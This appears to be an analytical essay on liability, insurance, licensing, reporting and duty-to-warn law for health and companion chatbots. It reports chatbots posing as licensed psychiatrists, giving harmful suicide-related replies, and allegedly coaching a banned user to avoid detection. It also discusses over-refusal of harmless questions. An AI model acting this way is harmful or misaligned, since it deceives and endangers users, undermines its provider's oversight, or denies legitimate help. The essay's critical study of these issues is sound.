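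In 1984 Shavell compared liability with regulation, meaning rules that apply before anyone is harmed. He argued that liability works better when companies know more about the risks than a regulator does, can pay for the harm they cause, and are likely to be sued for it, and when the courts cost less to run than the regulator. Where these conditions are only partly met, he thought society might need both.

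Providers know more than any agency about how their models behave in long conversations, which favours liability over regulation. Liability may also cost less to administer because courts act only after someone complains, although it is expensive for dozens of families to each prove what a chatbot did to one person. The low chance of a successful suit counts against liability.

Some companies can pay far more in damages than others. A company with $40 million can't lose more than $40 million, so it has no financial reason to spend $50 million on the safeguard, even if every death leads to a suit and courts multiply the damages. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof, and one of the best-known chatbot companies may have become one.

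### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its debts and property. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes the company as saying that high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had left it short of cash.

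The suits were probably not the main cause, since the company would have lost money even if nobody had sued. Computing cost it $56.1 million from January to August, or about $7 million a month, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, according to court filings that Bot Mutiny cites through 404 Media.

The families are nevertheless worse off. Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against a company, and people with claims have to seek payment alongside its other creditors. The settlements of January 2026 were also only agreements in principle. CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* describes preliminary settlements with five families, and F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent*, a German article citing Reuters, says they were neither final nor paid when the company filed. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports that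 the company hopes to use the bankruptcy to resolve all the legal claims against it together, including private suits.

The company may not have enough money to pay everyone it owes. On 2 December it announced two winning bids. A new company called Smirks and Pangs offered $24.7 million in cash for the app and the business, as CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports, and Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of the technology. The bids total $44.7 million, and Mint reports that the company estimated its liabilities at $50 million to $100 million. The lawyers and bankers handling the bankruptcy are generally paid before ordinary creditors, and a family with an unpaid settlement is usually an ordinary creditor. Any liability insurance the company holds could add to the money available.

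The families probably can't sue the buyer. The company asked the court to let it sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). After such a sale, people with older claims generally have to seek a share of the sale price instead of suing the new owner. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says the court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

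Much of the company's value was also in its engineers' skills, which creditors can't claim. Disney plans to pay 66 Character.AI employees $60 million a year, three times the price of the licence, according to Business Today's *Character.AI bankruptcy explained*. The founders and dozens of their colleagues had already left for Google in 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal. Megan Garcia sued a few weeks later (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Google is also a defendant, and F-NEWS points out that the bankruptcy does not automatically settle the claims against Google. Google's money may therefore matter more to some families than what the Delaware court distributes.

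Smirks and Pangs will be liable for any harm it causes, but it may have as little to lose as the previous owner. It was formed only on 13 November, according to Legal Reader's *States Challenge Proposed Character.AI Data Sale*. It may own little besides the app. The state attorneys general therefore didn't rely on future lawsuits. Their lawyer told the court that they wanted safeguards from any buyer, and they opposed the sale of children's chat records. Under the announced terms, Smirks and Pangs will not receive the accounts of users under 18.

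### What insurers cover

Insurance could enable small companies to pay damages. It could also give providers a reason to adopt good safeguards, if insurers charge less to those that have them. But an insurer that can't tell good safeguards from bad ones has to charge every provider about the same, and then being insured weakens a provider's incentive to be careful.

Some insurers have been withdrawing from AI risks. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American policies, introduced optional exclusions that let insurers leave injuries arising from generative AI out of ordinary business liability cover. W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, drafted a broader exclusion that would apply to almost any use of AI. A clinic's usual policy might therefore not cover what its website's chatbot tells patients.

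Other insurers sell separate cover for AI. In 2025 a Canadian company, Armilla, began offering policies from insurers at Lloyd's of London that pay out if a model performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. Such a policy might not help a business whose chatbot had flattered people from the start. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had as much as $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was far lower. It also reported that OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims itself.

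Insurers are cautious partly because the same model serves many people. Car crashes are mostly independent, so an insurer can predict roughly how many it will pay for in a year. A fault in a popular chatbot could produce thousands of claims at once.

### What companies changed after the suits

Companies have changed their products since families began to sue. Harrison Dupré (2026) notes in *Meta's Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications* that OpenAI and Character.AI added parental controls after litigation began, and that OpenAI assembled a panel of health experts. The most drastic change was Character.AI's announcement on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 from 24 November. The company called this "more conservative than our peers" in a statement quoted by Giella in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. In a complaint against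 the company, the Kentucky Attorney General objects that the change was not a complete ban.

Each of these changes followed a suit, but other pressures were present too:

| Change | Earlier suit | Other pressure or reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI adds parental controls, September 2025 | Raine, August 2025 | Federal Trade Commission inquiry into companion chatbots, September 2025 |
| OpenAI assembles its health panel, October 2025 | Raine | The same inquiry |
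| Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors, announced October 2025 | Garcia, October 2024 | California's law on companion chatbots, signed 13 October, and a US Senate bill to ban AI companions for minors, introduced the day before the announcement |
| OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT, February 2026 | Raine and several others | Most users had already moved to newer models |

Character.AI's decision came a year after Garcia sued and one day after the Senate bill, but this timing doesn't show that the bill mattered more, because a company can hardly plan such a change overnight. Companies also revise chatbots so often that some revision will follow almost any lawsuit. And news of a child's death can lead to both a lawsuit and a product change, without the lawsuit causing the change. OpenAI withdrew an especially flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, months before the Raines sued.

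In December 2025, state attorneys general from most of the country asked AI companies to commit to changes by 16 January 2026, according to the Connecticut Attorney General. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) says some companies had begun changing their policies to prepare for possible investigations.

The suits may still have mattered indirectly. The Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026) says they prompted California politicians to pass new bills on chatbot safety. If so, part of the law's effect came from the suits. Better evidence would come from comparing companies that faced similar publicity but different risks of being sued, or from internal documents showing why managers approved a change. The San Francisco cases could produce such documents if they get far enough.

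### When the chatbot refuses to help

Liability can also make chatbots too cautious. Suppose a traveller has missed three doses of her anti-seizure drug and can't reach a doctor. If a chatbot gives her bad advice and she has a seizure, she can sue, but she probably can't if it refused to discuss the subject, because courts are reluctant to make anyone liable for merely failing to help. A good answer earns the provider at most part of a monthly subscription. A company that thought only about its legal costs would have its chatbot refuse to answer her.

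Liability has discouraged useful products before. Around 1990 Vitek, an American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its implants injured patients. The patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won most of the cases, but it and other suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that patents for new implants then fell by about a third compared with patents for other medical devices.

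Chatbots can refuse too much. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 harmless questions that resembled dangerous ones. One was how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Meta's Llama 2 refused more than a third of the questions outright. The first lawsuits over deaths blamed on chatbots came later, so they can't have caused these refusals, and later models have generally done better on such tests. A statement by Sam Altman in October 2025, seven weeks after the Raines sued OpenAI, suggests a closer connection between lawsuits and restrictions. He said OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, and that this had made it less useful to many people who had no such problems.

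It is harder to measure what people lose when a chatbot refuses. In a 2024 study of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, 30 said it had stopped them from attempting suicide. These were self-reports, and the study had no comparison group, so it can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Still, a rule that removed such conversations might lead to some deaths while preventing others.

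Defenders of liability reply that refusals lose customers, so a provider already has a commercial reason to answer. If it pays for only a tenth of the harm it does, it is more likely to be careless than overcautious. They also argue that a provider can be careful without refusing. In August 2025 OpenAI described a method called safe completions, which trains a model to give the most helpful answer that is still safe instead of choosing between full help and refusal. For the traveller, that could mean explaining what the drug's leaflet says about missed doses, telling her which symptoms are an emergency, and suggesting that she ring a pharmacist. Defenders add that people with no other help have nobody to catch a chatbot's mistakes.

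The Hand formula and California's risk-benefit test both allow a court to count the help people would lose if an AI refused to answer. In practice, though, a jury meets the family of someone harmed by an answer but never the people a refusal would have harmed.

Companies may therefore become too cautious about some subjects and stay careless about others. A teenager's death after months of recorded conversations about suicide is the kind of harm that leads to a lawsuit, so providers have good reason to restrict those conversations. Someone who gradually stops seeing her friends because a chatbot is easier company will probably never sue, so the provider has much less financial reason to prevent her isolation.

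## Licences, human supervision and compulsory reporting

A lawsuit over a death comes too late for the person who died, but regulators can act earlier. *AI Chatbots Are Not Therapists. Reducing Harm Requires Regulation* (Dignum, Ericson and Tucker, 2025) argues that they must act, because it is unfair to leave users to resist software that companies design to win their trust. A regulator could reserve some kinds of advice for licensed humans, approve a chatbot before release and have clinicians supervise it, or make the provider report harm.

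### Keeping therapy for licensed humans

Since August 2025 Illinois has forbidden anyone to provide or advertise therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* allows a therapist to use AI for scheduling, billing and notes. She may not let it make therapeutic decisions or hold therapeutic conversations with clients, and she must approve any treatment plan it drafts. She keeps "full responsibility" for everything it produces. The act therefore makes a clinician responsible for AI only when the patient already has a clinician.

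The act effectively bans therapy by chatbots that people use by themselves, but the scope of the ban is unclear. The act defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health, which could include talking a user through a panic attack. But it exempts public self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy, and OpenAI could argue that this exemption covers ChatGPT.

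The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) bans AI systems that are "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a human did it. A general-purpose chatbot probably falls outside this ban, because its provider built it to discuss almost anything. The law also forbids providers to claim that their systems can give such care, or to knowingly program the systems to claim it. A company that breaks these rules risks a fine. A clinician who uses AI to give patients direct care commits unprofessional conduct and risks losing her licence.

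Utah regulates mental health chatbots instead of banning them. Its HB 452, codified in the Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025), covers software that converses much as a therapist would and that "a reasonable person would believe" can provide therapy or help manage a mental health condition. ChatGPT may well meet that definition, however OpenAI advertises it. The duties are light. The company must tell users that they are talking to an AI, label advertisements, and not sell what users write. Mondaq's *Utah Enacts AI Amendments Targeted at Mental Health Chatbots and Generative AI* explains that the company also has a defence if it writes a safety policy, files it with the state and follows it.

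California's law is the only one of the four that covers every health profession. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) forbids AI to imply that its advice comes from a licensed human and applies to any company that develops or deploys such a system. Licensing boards enforce it, which gives them some power over companies they do not license. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2025) lists early steps such as a notice in the board's newsletter and an enforcement code.

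| Law | Penalty | Whether it covers ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois therapy act | Up to $10,000 per violation | Unclear |
| Nevada AB 406 | Up to $15,000 per violation | Probably not the ban on providing care, but yes for the ban on claiming to |
| Utah HB 452 | Up to $2,500 per violation | Quite possibly |
| California AB 489 | Injunctions and existing remedies, with each forbidden term a separate violation | Yes |

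None of these laws would clearly have forbidden the schedule that ChatGPT allegedly wrote for Bowen Wan. Three of them concern mental health, and she was taking lamotrigine for epilepsy. California's would allow the schedule as long as the chatbot did not pose as a clinician. (She also lived in Washington, which has none of the four.)

More states are nevertheless passing therapy laws. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont as well as Illinois and Nevada. Public enforcement has been much rarer, and as of December 2026, Illinois did not appear to have announced a fine under its act.

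The best-known case rests on an ordinary medical licensing law. On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania's medical board sued Character Technologies over a chatbot character called Emilie, which had told a state investigator that it was a psychiatrist licensed in Pennsylvania and given a false licence number. Users had interacted with Emilie more than 45,000 times by mid-April, according to Mondaq's *Pennsylvania Sues Character.ai Over Chatbot That Posed As Licensed Psychiatrist*. The company answers that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries a disclaimer. The board does not have to show that anyone was injured, as the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) points out. It therefore avoids the argument about causation that makes the families' suits so difficult.

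The case was still pending in August, according to *AI Chatbot's Medical Claims Highlight Enforcement Risks* (Nath, Quinn and Humphries, 2026). The company's bankruptcy should not end it, since bankruptcy does not normally stop a state from enforcing its licensing laws. The suit does not seem to have deterred other companies much. *Multiple Chatbots Continue to Pose as Doctors* (White, 2026) reported in June that chatbots on five websites still claimed Pennsylvania medical licences. If the board wins, Emilie will have to stop claiming to be a doctor, but the ruling may not affect a chatbot that gives the same advice without the title.

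A New York bill, S7263A, would address the advice more directly. Under the bill, a company could not escape liability by telling users that they were talking to a machine. It passed the state Senate in May 2026 and then awaited a vote in the Assembly.

Licensing protects patients, but it also protects clinicians' incomes and disadvantages people who cannot get a clinician. A health workers' union and the California Medical Association sponsored AB 489. These are reasons to ask for evidence before a state bans software from giving advice, though not reasons to oppose a rule against software claiming credentials it lacks.

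### Attempts to override the states

President Trump and much of the technology industry want one national rule in place of such laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court. The White House released a framework in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal law overrides some state AI laws. The order, the framework and the FTC statement are not statutes, as Broadband Breakfast's *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes. Levy's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were legislating more six months after the order.

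Congress could override the states, and the leading House bill would partly do so. It began as the draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The version introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, covers only developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It would stop states from imposing new duties on those developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would still allow rules for companies that deploy AI, laws that apply to everyone, and protections for minors. Most therapy laws would therefore probably survive, but states might not be able to make OpenAI report deaths.

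*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and that the bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws and to expand incident reporting. At a debate covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), industry representative Matt Schruers complained of state laws that require a company to verify users' ages but restrict the data it could use to do so. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, said of the idea of a three-year freeze that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Congress had passed neither the bill nor a freeze by early December.

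### Approving a chatbot before release

Approval holds a manufacturer responsible before anyone relies on its product, by requiring evidence that the product is safe and works. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices, including software. On 6 November 2025 its Digital Health Advisory Committee, which can only advise, met to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI. The FDA asked the committee about a hypothetical chatbot prescribed to adults with depression, then about versions available without a prescription and versions for children. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on wellness products and on software that helps clinicians make decisions, but it does not appear to have issued specific rules for therapy chatbots since the meeting. As of May 2026 it had not approved any chatbot to diagnose, treat or cure a mental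 disorder, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026).

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disease, and the maker's own claims are the main evidence of that intention. OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care therefore helps keep it from being regulated as a device, while a company that openly sets out to treat depression has to prove that its chatbot can do so. Woebot, a therapy chatbot with mostly scripted replies, closed in June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT that the cost of meeting the FDA's requirements was a large part of the reason. Woebot's users could still turn to ChatGPT for help with their problems. Researchers at Dartmouth showed with a chatbot called Therabot that trials of therapy chatbots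 are possible, but the present rule requires them of the companies that are most open about offering treatment.

The European Union's AI Act has a similar weakness. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression would be a medical device and would usually count as high-risk, so its provider would have to manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight. But a general-purpose chatbot does not become high-risk just because people ask it about their medication. In July 2026 an amending law also postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

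Other parts of the Act already apply to chatbots such as ChatGPT. The Act bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, and it separately requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. OpenAI therefore has to answer to a European regulator for how it manages large-scale dangers, but it does not need approval to offer ChatGPT as an adviser.

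### A clinician who signs off

US states "expect licensed humans to remain accountable" when AI supports care, according to Legal 500's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026). For a public chatbot, the obvious way to meet that expectation would be for a clinician to review its riskiest conversations and approve the replies.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 850 million weekly users by the end of that year. Suppose that it now has 1.2 billion. Then the clinicians would have to review the conversations of

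$$0.0015 \times 1{,}200{,}000{,}000 = 1{,}800{,}000$$

people a week. At 15 minutes each, that is 450,000 hours, or the work of 11,250 clinicians who spend 40 hours a week on nothing else. About 18% of ChatGPT's users are American, so a service for them alone would need about 2,000 clinicians. That would be expensive, but a large company could do it.

It would not have helped Wan, whose conversations about her dose were not about suicide. If clinicians also spent 15 minutes on each of the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about health every week, they would need 75 million hours a week. That is the work of nearly 1.9 million full-time clinicians, far more than the number of doctors in the United States. Fifteen minutes would often be too short. Reading Wan's chat history, for example, would take 75 hours at one message per second.

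The reviewer might also miss the errors. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced group rated 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced group's accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. The results show that an expert who could have found the right answer alone may not find it after seeing a wrong one. The researchers planted the wrong suggestions, so the figures don't measure how often AI misleads radiologists in practice.

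Reviewing is harder when errors are rare. At four conversations an hour, a reviewer would see 160 a week. If one reply in 500 needed overruling (an invented figure), she would approve replies for about three weeks before one needed it, and then have a few minutes to notice.

Her signature would still be on it, so she could become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described in 2019 as a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator takes the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

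In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable and charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Vasquez had been looking at her phone and was partly to blame. But Uber had assigned one person to watch a car that seldom required her to intervene, a task people do badly, and had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

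A clinician with 15 minutes per user would be in much the same position as Vasquez. If a user died, the family could sue the clinician and her board could discipline her, while the provider pointed out that a licensed professional had approved the reply. Holding her responsible might not make the advice any safer.

This objection doesn't apply to every kind of supervision. The therapist in Illinois can fairly bear full responsibility because the law also gives her control by barring the AI from talking to her clients without her. Colorado has allowed AI to take part in therapeutic communication since August 2026, but only if the clinician, the client and the AI interact in real time, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Joins Other State AI Leaders in Regulating the Use of AI*. A clinician who is present can interrupt the AI, but she can only be present for one client at a time, so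 the AI does little for people who have no clinician.

Clinicians can also judge the system instead of each reply. In January 2026, Politico reported that Utah had let a company called Doctronic use AI to renew common prescriptions, with doctors reviewing the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software worked alone. This is closer to how a consultant gives a junior doctor more independence. But renewing a prescription is a much narrower task than talking to someone in despair, and 250 good renewals can't rule out an error that happens once in a thousand.

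A provider could keep checking its model by having clinicians read a random sample of conversations every week. If they read $n$ conversations and find no dangerous reply, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about $3/n$. With 3,000 conversations the limit is one in 1,000, and at 15 minutes each, reading them would take only 19 full-time clinicians. This would be a cheap and useful check, but even a rate just under one in 1,000 could mean nearly 1,800 dangerous conversations a week among the 1.8 million, and clinicians would never read most of them. The reviewers could reasonably be accountable for the quality of their sampling, and the provider for releasing a model with that failure rate.

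### Making companies report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), an early law requiring reports, regulates companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. ChatGPT has many other uses and remembers its users, so the law may well cover it, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that the law's scope is uncertain for general-purpose products.

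An operator must have a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must publish details of it. From July 2027 it must also report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The reports will describe its protocols and give the number of times it referred users to crisis services. They may contain only what the law lists, which does not include deaths, injuries or dangerous replies. A rise in referrals could mean that more users were in distress, that the company had more users, or that its software had become better at detecting distress. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to help more than 100 times. A report like this would include such referrals in its total but would not record his death.

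The law gives users more power to enforce it than it gives the state. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The state has no civil penalties to collect, according to Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots*. A plaintiff still has to show a violation, and a company that maintained a reasonable protocol might argue that it obeyed the law even though the protocol failed.

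New York's AI companion law, in force since November 2025, also requires a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and a reminder at least every three hours that the companion is not human. But it reverses the rest of this arrangement. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day from an operator that violates the law, while users get no new right to sue and companies do not have to report anything.

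Duties to report actual harm are narrower. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, and high-risk systems will have their own reporting rules. Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has to combine or publish these reports. California's law on frontier AI and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, mainly concern catastrophes and security failures, so a single death after bad medical advice would not have to be reported.

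### Why news reports cannot give a rate of harm

Without compulsory reports, researchers mostly count stories in the news. The number of stories depends on three things:

$$\text{reported cases} = \text{exposure} \times \text{rate of harm} \times \text{share reported}.$$

Exposure means the number of conversations in which harm could happen. If reported cases double, chatbots may have become more dangerous, more people may be using them, or journalists may have become more interested, and the count alone is not enough to tell which.

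Counts of reported incidents can be badly misleading, as Mengesha and colleagues show. They tried to measure how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm among American users, or failed to discourage them, in 2024 and 2025. They counted two cases for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries that each covered many cases, one about a statement by OpenAI and the other about harmful chatbot characters. A second database, run by the OECD, had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The measured increase was therefore threefold, about tenfold or at least five-thousandfold, depending on the method.

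They then estimated the rate from figures on usage and from OpenAI's own tests of its models:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful reply | 60% | 33% |

On these estimates, the number of harmful conversations rose by about two-thirds while the rate fell by almost half. If a newspaper reported that chatbots were doing more harm and OpenAI replied that they were getting safer, both could be telling the truth.

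The estimates are rough. They apply OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbots, and OpenAI measured its models on especially difficult conversations, so the true share of harmful replies was probably lower in both years. The researchers calculate only a 59% probability that exposure rose while the rate of harm fell. The apparent improvement also comes largely from OpenAI's grading of its own models. The estimates do not show what users did after receiving a harmful reply.

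### What drug reporting would add

Drug and device makers have to report outcomes. An American drug company must tell the FDA within 15 days of learning of a serious reaction that the drug's label does not mention. A device maker normally has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that its product may have caused or contributed to. Neither has to admit that its product was the cause, so a report can arrive long before a court would have enough evidence for a verdict.

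Such reports don't give a rate by themselves either, but they can show researchers what to investigate. In 1998 American doctors began giving infants RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus. By July 1999 a federal reporting system had received 15 reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction in vaccinated infants, and health officials recommended that doctors stop using the vaccine. Researchers then compared vaccinated and unvaccinated infants and estimated the risk at roughly one in 10,000.

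A similar system for chatbots would require providers to report the harm they know about, whether or not they were at fault. Providers would also have to supply usage figures, so that researchers could calculate rates of harm, and keep chat logs after a death. The system would need reports from people outside the company as well. A doctor who sees a sick infant can look up which vaccines the child has had, but a medical examiner has no routine way to learn that someone who died was taking advice from a chatbot. OpenAI had Wan's conversations but may not have known that she was dead. Her doctors and family learned of her death, but the conversations were on her account. A reporting duty that fell only on OpenAI would not have linked the conversations to her death unless somebody had told the company that she had died.

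## The duty to act when a user is in danger

A report about a death can only help later users. While a patient is still in danger, a clinician may have to act immediately, even if that means breaking confidentiality. One form of this obligation is the duty to protect, which requires a clinician to act, such as by giving a warning, when a patient is a serious danger to someone. Families of people allegedly killed by ChatGPT users are now asking American courts to place a similar duty on OpenAI.

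### The Tarasoff case

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The clinicians decided he should be confined and notified the campus police, who found him rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her about two months later.

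American law generally does not require people to protect someone from another person's violence unless they have a special relationship with the dangerous person or the victim. In Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist has such a relationship with a patient, and that it can create a duty toward someone the therapist has never met. The duty begins when the therapist determines, or reasonably should have determined, that the patient poses a serious danger of violence. The therapist must then take reasonable care to protect the potential victim, for example by warning them or calling the police.

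The duty can require therapists to break confidentiality. "The protective privilege ends where the public peril begins," the majority wrote. Justice William Clark, dissenting, predicted that patients would stop confiding in therapists and so violence would increase. He may have been right. In 2014 the economist Griffin Edwards compared states before and after they adopted a mandatory duty and estimated that it raised homicides by about 5%, but this is one study, and states that adopt such laws may differ in other ways.

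U.S. states differ on whether a therapist must act when a patient threatens someone. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 that impose a duty to warn or protect, 17 that permit a therapist to disclose a threat without requiring it, and four that do neither. States also differ on what triggers the duty. California's statute requires a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim, and a therapist meets the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify the victim and the police. Washington's Supreme Court went further in 2016 and extended the duty to anyone the patient might foreseeably endanger.

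The Tarasoff case concerned danger to others. A clinician whose patient is suicidal already owes that patient a duty of care, which may call for more frequent appointments, a safety plan or, in an emergency, admission to hospital against the patient's will. It doesn't always call for telling anyone, and in 1978 a California appeals court ruled that a psychiatrist had no duty to warn the parents of a suicidal patient. The court accepted that parents can sue a psychiatrist for failing to take proper care to prevent a suicide, but these parents had sued too late. One reason to treat the two dangers differently is that Tatiana Tarasoff could not protect herself from a threat she had never heard of, whereas a suicidal patient knows about the danger and may stop talking about it if the therapist tells others.

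### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge attack

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 people in British Columbia. She then killed five children and an education assistant at the local secondary school before taking her own life. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained that decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. In June 2025 an automated system flagged the account, and people at the company reviewed whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning". *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI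 detected the account through its efforts to find "furtherance of violent activities".

The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's safety team recommended telling the police and that the company's leaders vetoed it. They say Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, was responsible for the decision. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) quotes another executive, Jason Kwon, denying that Lehane had any part in the referral decision. His denial does not address the claim about the safety team.

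The attacker kept using ChatGPT through a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it found this account only after her name became public. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* recounts a Mother Jones report that OpenAI had banned her first account for discussing an attack on a well-known mall, and that ChatGPT then advised her through the second on how to avoid being flagged by OpenAI again.

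OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack. Canadian ministers then summoned its representatives to Ottawa and threatened legislation. Two days after the meeting, O'Leary's letter promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of returning users. It also described looser criteria, which let OpenAI refer a user to police even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. She wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under these criteria. She said only that the company had worked on the criteria "several months ago", and Global News got no answer when it asked exactly when the changes took effect. If OpenAI changed the criteria before February, it could have applied them to accounts it had already banned.

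In March Solomon asked OpenAI to revisit every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). In April Sam Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW. The province sued in September.

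### Whether a provider has a special relationship with its users

Sharma (2026) notes in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that British Columbia's complaint begins with Tarasoff, and that no court has yet applied that duty to an AI company. On 18 November OpenAI asked Jacqueline Scott Corley, the federal judge in California, to dismiss all 41 suits over the attack, arguing that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist (Infobae, *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo*, 2026).

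The lack of a licence matters for California's statute, which is about psychotherapists. It matters less for the reasoning in Tarasoff, which depended on the relationship between therapist and patient. A therapist takes on a particular person's care, is trained to judge how dangerous that person is, and can do something about the danger. OpenAI never agreed to care for the Tumbler Ridge attacker. But it sells a service that invites people to confide, can cut a user off, and had assigned people to judge whether she was dangerous. I find the last fact the most persuasive, because it makes OpenAI more like a therapist than a telephone company is.

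The province also argues that OpenAI publicly took on the job of detecting threats and then did it carelessly. This argument needs no comparison with therapy, but Sharma notes that the province may have to show that the authorities or the public relied on OpenAI to do the job. Another drawback is that a company that promised nothing could escape the duty.

The plaintiffs would have trouble even if the law treated OpenAI as a therapist. In 1980 California's Supreme Court found no duty to warn when a young offender had threatened to kill a child in his neighbourhood without saying which one. The attacker sent more than 10,000 messages, and OpenAI says none of them mentioned the school. A Californian psychotherapist who had read them might therefore have had no duty to warn anyone there, though a psychotherapist in Washington might have had one.

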